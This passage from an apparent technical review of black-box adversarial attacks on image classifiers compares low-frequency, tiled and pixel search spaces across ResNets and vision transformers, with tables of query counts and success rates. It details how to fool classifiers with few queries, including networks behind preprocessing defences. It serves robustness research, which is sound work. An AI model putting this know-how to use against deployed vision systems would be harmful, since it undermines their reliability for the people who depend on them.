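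Other evidence suggests that direction hardly matters. Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, added 1,000 random patterns of parallel bands to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of about 0.047. The median pattern changed 55.5% of VGG-19's predictions and 34.9% of Inception v3's, compared with 21.0% and 13.2% for pixel noise. The direction of the bands made no apparent difference. However, such a test might not detect a gap as small as the one between 73 and 83 queries.

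Repeating the ablation on networks trained on photographs rotated by 90 degrees would help identify the cause. If horizontal stripes then worked best, the cause would lie in the photographs.

### Vision transformers

The vision transformer ViT-B/16 divides a 224-pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels wide, and applies the same linear projection to each. Vertical stripes perturb all 14 patches in a column of the grid identically, so the projection is applied to only 14 different striped patterns, compared with 218 for a sliding 7-pixel filter. Chance matches between the stripes and the projection's weights should therefore be much rarer.

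The Square Attack starts more slowly on ViT-B/16. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, its median was 102 queries on that network and 31 on Inception v3, although its averages were similar. The paper concludes that the striped start is inefficient on transformers. The results are consistent with a weak start, since the start also affected the median more than the average on ResNet-50. But the test did not include other starting patterns, so the transformer may be harder to fool with any of them.

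*One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) finds that a vision transformer's sensitivity to perturbations follows a pattern that repeats from patch to patch, and attributes this to the projection that all patches share. Unlike random stripes, an initial perturbation that repeats every 16 pixels would push all the patches in the same direction.

*ResVision* (2026) suggests that later layers may also discard much of what the projection picks up. It shifted a striped grating by half a period, which swaps the light and dark stripes, and compared the network's representations before and after. For stripes 4 pixels wide, the cosine distance between them, which is 0 for identical directions and 2 for opposite ones, was 1.63 after the patch projection and 0.05 at the end of the encoder. The encoder's output therefore barely depends on where the stripes are, but it may still depend on whether they are present,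 which an attack could exploit.

Evidence about frequency is mixed. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022), an attack on the phases of an image's waves produced mostly high-frequency distortion on ResNet-50 and mostly low-frequency distortion on the other models. This suggests that stripes, which have most of their energy at high frequencies, would suit ResNet-50 better. But *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) found that an ordinary ViT-B was highly sensitive to high-frequency noise.

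Training data may matter as much as architecture. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021), single-wave noise caused far fewer errors on the transformer ViT-L/16 than on ResNet-50. BiT, a convolutional network, also made fewer errors than ResNet-50, and both BiT and ViT-L/16 were pretrained on a larger dataset.

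## What happens when the search is confined to chosen frequencies?

Tiles, squares and stripes all mix many spatial frequencies, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of shape. An attacker can instead choose the frequencies directly by building every perturbation from a fixed set of cosine waves. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, added this restriction to two existing black-box attacks and measured how much it hinders a white-box attacker.

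### Drawing noise from the lowest frequencies

The DCT coefficients of a d × d colour channel form a d × d table, with the lowest frequencies in the top-left corner. Guo and colleagues draw random numbers for the rd × rd entries in that corner, set the other entries to zero, and apply the inverse transform to get a pattern of pixels. In a row of four pixels with r = 1/2, only the constant wave and the half-cycle wave remain. If their coefficients are 1 and −0.5, the pattern is (0.17, 0.36, 0.64, 0.83), a smooth ramp. An attack that already draws random directions can use these patterns instead with no other change.

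One experiment compared values of r by adding noise of a fixed ℓ2 length to 1,000 ImageNet images and counting how often ResNet-50 changed its prediction. Noise drawn from all frequencies (r = 1) had the lowest success rate. The success rate was highest near r = 1/8, where the subspace has 3 × 28 × 28 = 2,352 of the 150,528 dimensions.

Under the linear approximation, this optimum depends on how the gradient's power is spread across frequencies. Let c be the cosine between the gradient and its low-frequency part. Noise from the subspace then typically changes the loss by c/r times as much as pixel noise of the same length; the corresponding factor for tiles is k·c_k. The square of c/r is the gradient's average power per coefficient inside the corner, relative to the average over the whole table. If that average peaks at r = 1/8, the gradient has more power per coefficient between 1/16 and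 1/8 than below 1/16.

### What the restriction costs a white-box attacker

Searching a small subspace can work only if it contains adversarial perturbations. Guo and colleagues tested this for low frequencies with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses the network's gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They applied the DCT to the gradient at each step and dropped the high-frequency coefficients.

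| Frequencies kept | Dimensions | Success rate | Mean squared error | Error relative to r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 150,528 | 100% | 0.0000278 | 1 |
| r = 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 0.0000694 | 2.5 |
| r = 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 0.000161 | 5.8 |
| r = 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 0.000156 | 5.6 |

At r = 1/8 the attack still succeeds on every image, with perturbations about 1.6 times as long. The error at r = 1/32 is slightly lower than at r = 1/16, probably because the average covers only the easier images on which the attack succeeded.

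If the loss were linear, the shortest successful perturbation inside the subspace would have 1/c² times the squared error of the shortest overall, where c² is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the subspace. A factor of 2.5 would mean that 1.6% of the dimensions contain 40% of the gradient's squared length. That is probably too high, since *QEBA* measured only 25% in a subspace four times as large, on a different network. The loss is curved, and a white-box attack can follow it to points where low frequencies affect the loss more than at the original image.

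### Query savings for NES and the boundary attack

Guo and colleagues replaced the Gaussian directions in NES with low-frequency ones and kept the estimator unchanged. They used r = 1/2 for every image and found that the exact value made little difference. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with a limit of 100,000 queries, the change reduced the median from 22,389 queries to 12,444 and raised the success rate from 94.7% to 98.6%.

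That is a saving by a factor of 1.8 from a subspace with a quarter of the dimensions. If the subspace contained the whole gradient, the saving would be at most a factor of 4. Cheng and colleagues' tiled RGF attack saved a factor of between 1.4 and 2.

The boundary attack uses only the classifier's predicted labels. It starts from a perturbation large enough that the image is misclassified, then moves back towards the original image. At each step it adds random noise without increasing the distance to the original, then moves a little closer, and it keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. Restricting the noise to low frequencies cut the median number of queries needed for success from 4,020 to 1,128, where success meant a mean squared error below 0.001 (an ℓ2 length of about 12.3).

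Part of this saving comes from making fewer queries per step rather than from the restriction to low frequencies. The original version uses two queries per step, one after adding the noise and one after moving towards the image, while the low-frequency version uses one. The median number of steps fell from 2,010 to 1,128, a factor of 1.8, which is the same as for NES.

The method of choosing r may also make the reported saving look too large. For each image, the attack ran in parallel with r = 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, and the worse half of the runs was dropped every 500 steps. The first round alone takes at least 2,000 queries across the four runs, more than the reported median. If that median leaves out the discarded runs, the real saving is smaller.

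The original boundary attack and its low-frequency version differed most when the classifier transformed each image before classifying it. With JPEG compression, or with colours reduced to 3 bits per channel, the original attack made no progress. The low-frequency version reduced the average squared error to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries, without any information about which transformation was in use.

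### Low frequencies or just fewer dimensions?

These results leave open whether low frequencies are special or whether any smaller search space would help. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested this with four masks that keep the same number of DCT coefficients:

- low: the top-left corner of the table, as in the method of Guo and colleagues
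- high: the highest rows and columns
- middle: a band with equal numbers of coefficients removed below and above it
- random: rows and columns chosen at random, averaged over three draws

The masks kept from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 of the 299 × 299 coefficients. A 128 × 128 mask keeps 18.3% of them. The attack was a version of PGD with momentum, run on 1,000 images. It used gradients from the target itself, from the target without its defence, or from other networks, and made no black-box queries.

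The low mask beat the other three in every setting. Smoothing the perturbation with a Gaussian filter, or shrinking it and then enlarging it by bilinear interpolation, gave the same trends as the low mask. The benefit therefore did not come from reducing the number of dimensions, which fits the argument that a random subspace saves nothing.

Whether the low mask also beat an attack with no mask depended on the target:

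| Target | Source of the gradients | Low mask compared with no mask |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network (NASNet) | The target itself | Worse |
| Undefended network | Other undefended networks | No better |
| Adversarially trained network, one step | The target itself | Better |
| Adversarially trained network, ten steps | The target itself | Slightly worse or equal |
| Adversarially trained network, ten steps, targeted | The target itself | Better |
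| Adversarially trained network behind a preprocessing defence | The network without the defence | Much better |
| Defended networks | Other networks | Better if untargeted; both fail if targeted |

The preprocessing defences were the four best entries in a 2017 competition, including a trained denoiser, random resizing and median smoothing. Low-frequency perturbations fooled defended networks about as easily as undefended ones, and the winning entry, the denoiser, gave no protection against them. Sharma and colleagues suggest that adversarial training rarely produces low-frequency examples, so it leaves networks vulnerable to them.

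The low-frequency advantage over an unrestricted attack thus disappears on undefended networks. This doesn't contradict the query savings on an undefended ResNet-50. A white-box attacker already has the whole gradient, so a mask can only restrict the attack. A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient from queries, and needs fewer of them in a smaller subspace that keeps enough of the gradient. A middle band could also save queries if the gradient were strong there. Sharma and colleagues did not run the four masks inside a query attack, which would test this directly.

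The advantage of low frequencies also disappeared on the small images of CIFAR-10. Against an adversarially trained network, a white-box attack succeeded on 54.6% of images when it used all frequencies, 46.4% with only the lowest 16 × 16 and 26.5% with only the lowest 4 × 4. At an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, perturbations built from the lowest 128 × 128 frequencies or fewer are also visible, while unrestricted ones are not.

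### DCT, bilinear and tiled subspaces of the same size

*QEBA* compares smooth subspaces of equal size in a query attack. It builds on HopSkipJump, a label-only attack that estimates the gradient at a point on the decision boundary by adding small random perturbations and checking which side of the boundary each one lands on. Three versions draw the perturbations from subspaces of 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the total:

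- QEBA-S enlarges a 56 × 56 grid of random numbers by bilinear interpolation.
- QEBA-F uses the lowest quarter of DCT frequencies per side.
- QEBA-I uses the main principal components of gradients from five surrogate networks, computed on 280,000 images.

The table shows the share of 50 targeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-18 that reached a mean squared error of 0.001.

| Queries | All dimensions | Bilinear | DCT | Principal components |
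|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |

Each attack accounts for two percentage points of the success rate, so the bilinear and DCT versions never differ by more than one image here. At a threshold ten times stricter, the bilinear version reached 70% and the DCT version 66% after 20,000 queries, a gap of two images. On a face-recognition network, their results were identical at every threshold and query count.

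This is unsurprising, because the two kinds of noise are nearly the same. By the filter formula, noise interpolated from a 56 × 56 grid has nearly 90% of its energy in the lowest quarter of frequencies per side. Random 4-pixel tiles, which also have 9,408 free values, have about 61% there, and pixel noise has 6%. *QEBA* did not test tiles. Their sharp edges put more energy outside the low band, so comparing them with the DCT subspace would be more likely to reveal any difference between blocks and waves.

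If gradients have the same statistics everywhere in the image, their principal components are waves, and the method learns from data which frequencies have the strongest gradients. It did no better than taking the lowest frequencies, so low frequencies may already be close to the best choice for a subspace of this size. *QEBA* offers a different explanation, that 280,000 gradients are too few to find good components among 150,528 dimensions.

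### How wide should the band be?

Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBA^K*, varied the width of the band with everything else fixed. Their attack moves along the decision boundary as label-only attacks do, but it reads the class probabilities to estimate the gradient. It can also require several top labels to change at once, and K is the number of labels. The reduction factor f is 1/r, so f = 4 keeps the lowest quarter of frequencies per side, the same 9,408 dimensions as in QEBA-F. These results are for targeted attacks on the top two labels of ResNet-50, on 100 images:

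| Reduction factor f | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median ℓ2 length after 4,000 queries | 15.8 | 12.6 | 11.7 | 9.3 | 11.7 | 10.2 |
| Median ℓ2 length after 8,000 queries | 10.3 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Success within length 20, 4,000 queries | 47% | 59% | 64% | 72% | 66% | 68% |
| Success within length 20, 8,000 queries | 89% | 94% | 95% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

The gain from f = 1 to f = 4 is clear. The differences among f = 3, 4, 6 and 8 are within sampling error for success rates on 100 images, so an attacker who guesses the width wrong by a factor of two loses little.

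The best width also depends on how many queries the attack uses. Noise that gets a single query does best near r = 1/8. An attack with thousands of queries can get most of the benefit of a small subspace and then gains from a larger one. At f = 8 the subspace has 2,352 dimensions, fewer than the 4,000 or 8,000 queries in this test, though the gradient changes during the attack and some queries go to remeasuring it. This may be why Reza and colleagues found the best results at r = 1/4 and why r = 1/2 worked for NES in attacks of more than 10,000 queries.

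An attacker can also choose the frequency band separately for each image. The boundary attack of Guo and colleagues did this by trial, which took extra queries. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, choose the band from the image itself, which takes no queries. They split the clean image into blocks, apply the DCT to each, and use the resulting statistics to set how strongly the random starting pattern uses each frequency band.

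Earlier label-only attacks of this family start by raising every pixel value, then flip the signs of smaller and smaller chunks of the image, much as SignHunter does with scores. Liu and colleagues prove that their starting pattern has a higher expected cosine similarity with the gradient's signs than a random one. Their search then flips regions that follow the shapes in the pattern, because flipping a chunk that mixes regions of opposite gradient sign produces little net change. The attack outperformed other label-only attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, especially with few queries. Because it changed both the starting pattern and the search, its lead does not isolate the effect of the frequency profile.

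### SimBA: a good prior with a weak search

The effect of the prior is easy to see in SimBA, the attack in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, because its search is simple. SimBA goes through a fixed list of perpendicular directions, each of length 1, in random order and without repeats. For each direction, it adds a step of 0.2 to the image and checks whether the probability of the true class falls. If not, it subtracts the step, and if that fails too, it moves on to the next direction.

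Each direction is one colour value of one pixel in the pixel version, and one cosine wave in the DCT version, called SimBA-DCT. SimBA-DCT starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds another 1/32 whenever it has tried them all. On ResNet-50, 98% of the waves lowered the probability of the true class when either added or subtracted, compared with 73% of the pixel values.

| Attack on ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Median queries | Average queries | Average ℓ2 length | Success rate |
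|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, pixels | 944 | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| Untargeted, DCT | 582 | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |
| Targeted, pixels | 7,038 | 7,899 | 9.53 | 100% |
| Targeted, DCT | 4,854 | 8,824 | 7.04 | 96.5% |

Searching over low-frequency waves instead of pixels cut the median number of queries for untargeted attacks by a factor of 1.6. In targeted attacks it lowered the median but raised the average, because some images needed very many queries, and on a few the attack never succeeded. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* attributes these failures to the restriction, since some images may have no suitable perturbation among the low frequencies. On CIFAR-10 the waves saved no queries, averaging 353 against 322 for pixels.

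Under a fixed ℓ2 budget of 5, SimBA-DCT falls well behind the Square Attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues report these failure rates at 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | 35.5% | 12.7% | 7.9% |
| Square Attack | 7.1% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

On the images where SimBA-DCT, the Square Attack and the bandit attack all succeeded, SimBA-DCT also needed about twice as many queries as the Square Attack (563 versus 287 on ResNet-50, for example).

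Andriushchenko and colleagues point to SimBA's small steps and to the fact that it can't undo a poor one, since every later direction is perpendicular to it. By the Pythagorean theorem, T accepted steps of 0.2 give a perturbation of length 0.2·√T, which reaches the limit of 5 at T = 625. If nearly every wave helps and half of them need a second query, the attack reaches this limit after about 940 queries and can't use the other 9,000.

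By then the perturbation gives 625 waves equal weight, however strongly the loss responds to each. If the gradient's coefficients follow a bell curve, the perturbation's cosine with the gradient on Inception v3 is only about 0.31·c, where c is the cosine between the gradient and its low-frequency part. To improve on this, the attack would have to move some of the perturbation's length from the weak waves to the strong ones. The Square Attack does something similar in pixel space, moving part of its budget from one window to another at every step.

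The default step size explains part of the gap. Halving it to 0.1 allows four times as many steps within the same length, so the attack would test about 2,500 waves and roughly double its cosine. Reza and colleagues used a step of 0.1 for SimBA-DCT because they found the default often made the perturbations too large for small budgets.

Their own attack shows how far a low-frequency prior can go with a search that revises its estimates. The table compares it with the Square Attack on ResNet-50, for attacks that have to change only the top label:

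| Attack | ℓ2 budget | Queries | Square Attack, success | GSBA^K, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 4 | 10,000 | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Untargeted | 2 | 1,000 | 50.7% | 50.4% |
| Untargeted | 2 | 10,000 | 85.6% | 94.6% |
| Untargeted | 1 | 10,000 | 58.1% | 76.8% |
| Targeted | 4 | 10,000 | 35.5% | 71.6% |

GSBA^K and the Square Attack perform similarly when queries are few or the perturbation budget is large. GSBA^K does better when the budget is small and there are enough queries to refine the perturbation. Reza and colleagues ran the Square Attack with its default settings, so tuning its schedule for small ℓ2 budgets might narrow the gap.

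## Are image classifiers really most sensitive to low frequencies?

Studies of which frequencies image classifiers are most sensitive to appear to conflict, mostly because they use different units for frequency and partly because they measure different things. Random noise fools ResNet-50 most often when it comes from the lowest eighth of the DCT frequencies per side, and Sharma and colleagues found that a low-frequency mask beats every other mask of the same size. These results suggest that a query attack should search low frequencies. Yin and colleagues, however, found that normally trained networks are sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies.

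### The Fourier heat map

Yin and colleagues tested one wave at a time, without using gradients or search. They scaled each wave to a fixed ℓ2 length v and added it to every test image, separately in each colour channel and with a random sign. They then plotted the network's error rate on the altered images as the colour of one point on a map, and repeated the test for every frequency to fill in the rest. The point (i, j) stands for a wave that repeats i times across the image in one direction and j times in the other, with zero frequency at the centre of the map and the highest frequencies at the edges.

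On CIFAR-10, with v = 4 and a Wide ResNet, the error was high everywhere except in a small region at the centre. On ImageNet, with v = 15.7 and a ResNet-50, the pattern was the same, but the main map covers only the central 63 × 63 square, up to 31 cycles per image in each direction. In a map of the full spectrum at v = 40, the error is at least 95% over a large area around the centre.

The usual ℓ2 budget for attacks on ImageNet is 5, and the ImageNet waves have norms at least three times that. Some waves with norm 15.7 cut accuracy to below 30%, and some with norm 24 cut it to below 10%. The heat map therefore shows how a network responds to large, unoptimised perturbations. This may not match how its loss changes close to the original image.

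### Converting to cycles per image

The DCT and the Fourier transform index frequencies differently. On a row of N pixels, the Fourier wave with index i completes i cycles. The DCT wave with index k is cos(π(2n + 1)k / 2N) at pixel n. Its angle grows by about πk across the row, so it completes about k/2 cycles. On a 224-pixel image, the band with r = 1/8 ends at about DCT index 28, so it covers roughly 0 to 14 cycles per image.

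| Range on a 224-pixel image | Cycles per image in each direction |
|---|---|
| DCT band, r = 1/32 | 0 to 3 |
| DCT band, r = 1/16 | 0 to 6.5 |
| DCT band, r = 1/8 | 0 to 13.5 |
| DCT band, r = 1/4 | 0 to 27.5 |
| Main ImageNet heat map | 0 to 31 |
| DCT band, r = 1/2 | 0 to 55.5 |
| Whole spectrum | 0 to 112 |

The main ImageNet heat map covers about the same range as a DCT band with r = 0.28, so nearly all the frequencies it shows as sensitive are ones that researchers on query attacks call low. Within the r = 1/8 band, sensitivity is low only at the very centre. If this low-sensitivity region reached 3 cycles in each direction, for example, it would contain 49 of the band's 784 waves per channel, or 6%, and noise spread evenly over the band would put 94% of its energy on the other waves.

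Guo and colleagues' white-box tests also suggest that classifiers are less sensitive to the very lowest frequencies. When their attack could use only the lowest 3 cycles, its success rate fell to about half. Part of that drop comes from having fewer dimensions to work with.

The number of cycles that a given r allows depends on the size of the image. On a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, r = 1/8 leaves four DCT waves per side, the fastest of which completes 1.5 cycles. In a separate test with noise of length 8, Yin and colleagues found that the normally trained CIFAR-10 network resisted noise of up to one cycle per image particularly well, with less than half the error rate of networks trained on noisy or adversarial images. So a band that works well for attackers on ImageNet falls mostly inside or next to the range that the normal CIFAR-10 network resists. This fits SimBA's results, in which cosine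 waves saved queries on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

Other papers define low frequency differently. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), which uses heat maps to compare CIFAR-10 networks with most of their weights removed, counts a wave as low-frequency if |i| + |j| is at most 8. That includes stripes that repeat every four pixels. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) sorts frequencies into the 64 waves of an 8 × 8 pixel block, as JPEG compression does. Apart from the constant one, the slowest wave in such a block completes half a cycle in 8 pixels, which is equivalent to 14 cycles across a 224-pixel image. The half of these waves that the paper counts as low includes stripes that repeat about every 2.3 pixels.

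### One wave, a whole spectrum, or noise from a band

Three measurements of frequency sensitivity can rank the same frequencies in opposite orders, though they are often treated as equivalent. They are the classifier's error when a single fixed wave is added to the image, the spectrum of the gradient or of an optimised perturbation, and the success rate of random noise drawn from one frequency band.

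Suppose a gradient of length 1 has 1,000 frequency coefficients, 100 low and 900 high, and the low ones hold a quarter of its squared length.

| | Low band | High band |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gradient's squared length | 25% | 75% |
| Loss increase from the best perturbation of length 1 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Typical loss change from random noise of length 1 | 0.050 | 0.029 |

A plot of total power would show this gradient as mostly high-frequency, and an attacker who knows the gradient and can use only one band should choose the high one. To first order, the best perturbation in a band depends on the band's total power, while the effect of random noise depends on the average power per wave. An attacker who has to guess should therefore choose the low band, where random noise has 1.7 times the effect. Estimating the gradient to a given cosine also takes about a third as many queries there,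 as long as that cosine is well below 0.5, the highest the low band allows.

The spectra that Krishnamachari and colleagues measured on ImageNet peak at middle frequencies. They added up the power in rings, and larger rings contain more waves, so the peak doesn't necessarily mean that individual middle-frequency waves are the strongest. For example, if the power of a single wave fell as e^(−ρ/40), with ρ in cycles per image, the total in each ring would be proportional to ρ·e^(−ρ/40). That total peaks at 40 cycles per image, even though the lowest-frequency waves would be the strongest individually.

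Testing fixed waves one at a time can reveal differences that an average over a band hides. If the lowest-frequency 6% of waves in the low band had no effect, a heat map of the individual waves would show a hole in the middle, but the typical effect of random noise from the band would fall by only about 3%, assuming the other waves kept their strength.

Heat maps and gradient spectra agree fairly well on small images. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that a standard CIFAR-10 network made the most errors under waves of medium to high frequency, while a network for SVHN house numbers made the most under waves of low to medium frequency. Both results were in line with the networks' gradients. When they trained networks with a penalty on gradient power outside a chosen range, the frequencies that caused the most errors also shifted.

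Neither measurement predicts how a structured pattern will affect a classifier. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise that had the same average power as fog at each frequency but a different spatial arrangement. The network became more robust to single low-frequency waves, yet its accuracy on images with the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. A tile pattern and smooth noise could also share a spectrum but differ in arrangement, so an attacker can use a heat map to choose a frequency range but not to choose between shapes.

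### A flat spectrum that is also high-frequency

Yin and colleagues also analysed the perturbations that PGD finds. In a figure caption, they describe those of the normally trained network as uniformly distributed across frequencies, but in the main text they describe them as more concentrated in high frequencies than natural images are.

Both can be true, because the power of natural images falls steeply with frequency, roughly as its inverse square. In a 32-pixel natural image, counting rings up to 16 cycles, about 20% of the power is above 8 cycles. A flat spectrum has 74% there, because most of the waves counted are above 8 cycles. The perturbation therefore has a much larger share of its power at high frequencies than a photograph does, even though it doesn't favour them.

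If the gradient itself had a flat spectrum, the tiled cosine would take its white-noise value and tiles would save nothing. But spectra of ℓ∞ perturbations tend to understate how much a tile prior can save, because a perturbation under an ℓ∞ budget usually looks rougher than the gradient behind it. PGD keeps only the signs of the gradient, and Maiya and colleagues point out that taking signs moves some low-frequency information into high frequencies. For instance, the sign of a pure sine wave is a square wave, which has 81% of its power at the original frequency and 19% at higher frequencies.

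### Adversarial training

Adversarial training moves a network's sensitivity towards low frequencies. In the CIFAR-10 heat maps, it made the network much more robust to high-frequency waves and somewhat less robust to the lowest-frequency ones, and PGD's perturbations had spectra like those of natural images. Maiya and colleagues object to describing this as a general shift from high to low frequencies. They saw that shift on CIFAR-10, but their ImageNet network was already most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training only concentrated its sensitivity further.

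This predicts that larger tiles work better against robust networks. The evidence is mixed. When the Square Attack runs as part of AutoAttack, its first squares cover 80% of the image, but coarse tiles lowered the bandit attack's success rate on a robust CIFAR-10 network. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* reports that RIBA, which uses no tiles on 32-pixel images, fooled a strong robust network on 18 of 100 images. White-box PGD with the same number of steps also reached 18%, so tiles could have reduced the number of queries against that network but could hardly have raised the success rate.

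### The dataset

To test the effect of the dataset, Maiya and colleagues ran PGD against ResNet-18 networks and took the DCT of the gradient of the network's highest score with respect to the perturbation. The gradient was strongest at high frequencies on CIFAR-10, and at low to middle frequencies on ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller version with 64-pixel images. The pattern held for VGG-16, under an ℓ2 budget, and when they shrank the ImageNet images before training. The last test suggests that image content matters more than the number of pixels.

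They also trained networks on images missing 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies. This lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Networks trained on ImageNet thus depend far more on coarse structure than those trained on the other two datasets, and an attacker can disturb that structure with coarse patterns.

SVHN supports the same conclusion. Its images are as small as those of CIFAR-10, but networks trained on it respond mostly to low frequencies. They are also more robust overall. The standard network of Krishnamachari and colleagues kept an average accuracy of 77.4% on SVHN and 31.5% on CIFAR-10 across all single waves of length 4.

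The dataset also matters for vision transformers. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) computed the spectra of PGD perturbations and found that a standard ViT-B/16 on ImageNet relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, but still more on middle frequencies than an adversarially trained ViT-B/16.

These results predict that tiles save the most queries on large photographs, as in ImageNet, and that on 32-pixel images they help with house numbers (SVHN) but not much with CIFAR-10. The query counts fit the predictions for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The SVHN prediction would be easy to test by running one attack with and without tiles on both small datasets. Training can also change the sensitivity profile on a fixed dataset. According to *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a network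 that extracts more information from low frequencies also has adversarial perturbations more concentrated there.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Researchers disagree about which of the two architectures is more sensitive to low frequencies. Several found that it is the transformers:

- *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) limited PGD to chosen frequencies. Vision transformers resisted high-frequency perturbations better than convolutional networks did, but hybrids that start with convolutional blocks lost this advantage.
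- Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, concluded that transformers learn more low-frequency features.
- Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, attributed successful attacks to middle and high frequencies on convolutional networks, and to low and middle ones on ViT, Swin and DeiT, three types of transformer.

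Others found the opposite. Krishnamachari and colleagues measured gradients on ImageNet that were strongest at middle and high frequencies for a vision transformer, and at lower frequencies for Inception v3. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* reports that the smallest perturbations that fooled a transformer spread over almost the whole frequency spectrum, while those that fooled ResNet-50 and the convolutional network BiT stayed near the low end.

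Chen and colleagues' 2025 study is the broadest of these, with three datasets and four attacks, but its method has a weakness. They compared the network's accuracy on clean and adversarial images after applying the same low-pass filter to both. On convolutional networks the gap was close to zero when only low frequencies remained, and it grew as the filter let more through. But the gap can't exceed the accuracy on clean images, and Krishnamachari and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 classified only 18.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after a severe low-pass filter, where chance is 10%. The near-zero gap may therefore mean only that the network could no longer recognise the images.

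On the transformers, the gap was already 10 to 20 percentage points at low frequencies. That is good evidence that low-frequency changes can fool transformers, but it doesn't show that they are more sensitive to such changes than convolutional networks.

Pretraining can change a network's sensitivity profile even when the architecture stays the same. *FastDINOv2* (2025) pretrained vision transformers with a frequency-based curriculum that began with coarse image content. Compared with ordinary pretraining, this considerably lowered the error at the low frequencies in the center of the heat map and raised it at middle to high frequencies. The conflicting studies used networks with different training, so some of their disagreement may come from training rather than from the use of convolutions or attention.

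Tiles should save at least as many queries on transformers as on convolutional networks if transformers respond mostly to low frequencies, and fewer if they respond to middle and high frequencies. A toy experiment by Benz and colleagues suggests that the position of the tiles could also matter. They trained small networks to tell an image with a vertical stripe from one with a horizontal stripe. The perturbation that fooled the convolutional network consisted of repeated stripes, while the one that fooled the transformer consisted of square patches, probably because the transformer divides its input into patches. An attacker might therefore do best with tiles that line up with those patches.

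### Query counts on transformers

Benz and colleagues ran the bandit attack, with its tiles and memory, on 100 images under an ℓ2 budget of 5 and a limit of 10,000 queries. In the table, "extra data" marks networks pretrained on a much larger image collection. The last column is calculated from the other two and counts each failure as 10,000 queries.

| Network | Success rate | Average over successes | Average with failures as 10,000 |
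|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98% | 861 | 1,044 |
| ResNet-50 | 94% | 743 | 1,298 |
| ResNet-18, extra data | 97% | 564 | 847 |
| ResNet-50, extra data | 85% | 893 | 2,259 |
| ViT-B/16, extra data | 91% | 1,307 | 2,089 |
| ViT-L/16, extra data | 81% | 2,558 | 3,972 |

The transformers look harder to attack, but a ResNet-50 with extra training data is about as hard as ViT-B/16. With 100 images, a success rate near 90% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the smaller differences mean little. The transformers were also harder to attack when the attacker knew the weights. The smallest perturbations found by a Carlini-Wagner attack had an average ℓ2 norm of 0.468 on ViT-B/16 and 0.371 on the ordinary ResNet-50. Some of the extra queries are therefore needed because the network is more robust in general, which would slow attacks with or without tiles.

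The Square Attack works almost as well on vision transformers as on ResNets. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, ran it on 1,000 images at ε = 0.03. It failed on 0.0% of images for ResNet-18, 0.7% for ResNet-50, 0.9% for ViT-tiny and 1.2% for ViT-small. Their appendix lists a limit of 100 iterations, which seems inconsistent with so few failures, so the rates are more useful for comparing networks than for measuring the attack's speed.

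In the 2026 tests with RIBA, the Square Attack's average on ViT-B/16 was also close to its average on Inception v3. Only its median was clearly higher on ViT-B/16, perhaps because Andriushchenko and colleagues tuned the striped start on a convolutional network.

The same tests included SimBA, which changes the image one direction at a time. SimBA's average was 7.1 times the Square Attack's on Inception v3 and 5.7 times on ViT-B/16. If large squares worked much worse on transformers, this gap should have shrunk more. The comparison is rough because the two attacks differ in their search as well as their patterns, and SimBA failed on 15% to 20% of the images. A direct test would run the same attack with and without tiles on the same transformer.

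Attacks that see only labels show large differences among the transformers themselves. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) gives these success rates on ImageNet for the Triangle Attack, which searches among low DCT frequencies:

| Network | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | Transformer | 69.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | Convolutional | 63.7% |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 61.3% |
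| SENet-154 | Convolutional | 48.9% |
| Swin | Transformer | 23.1% |
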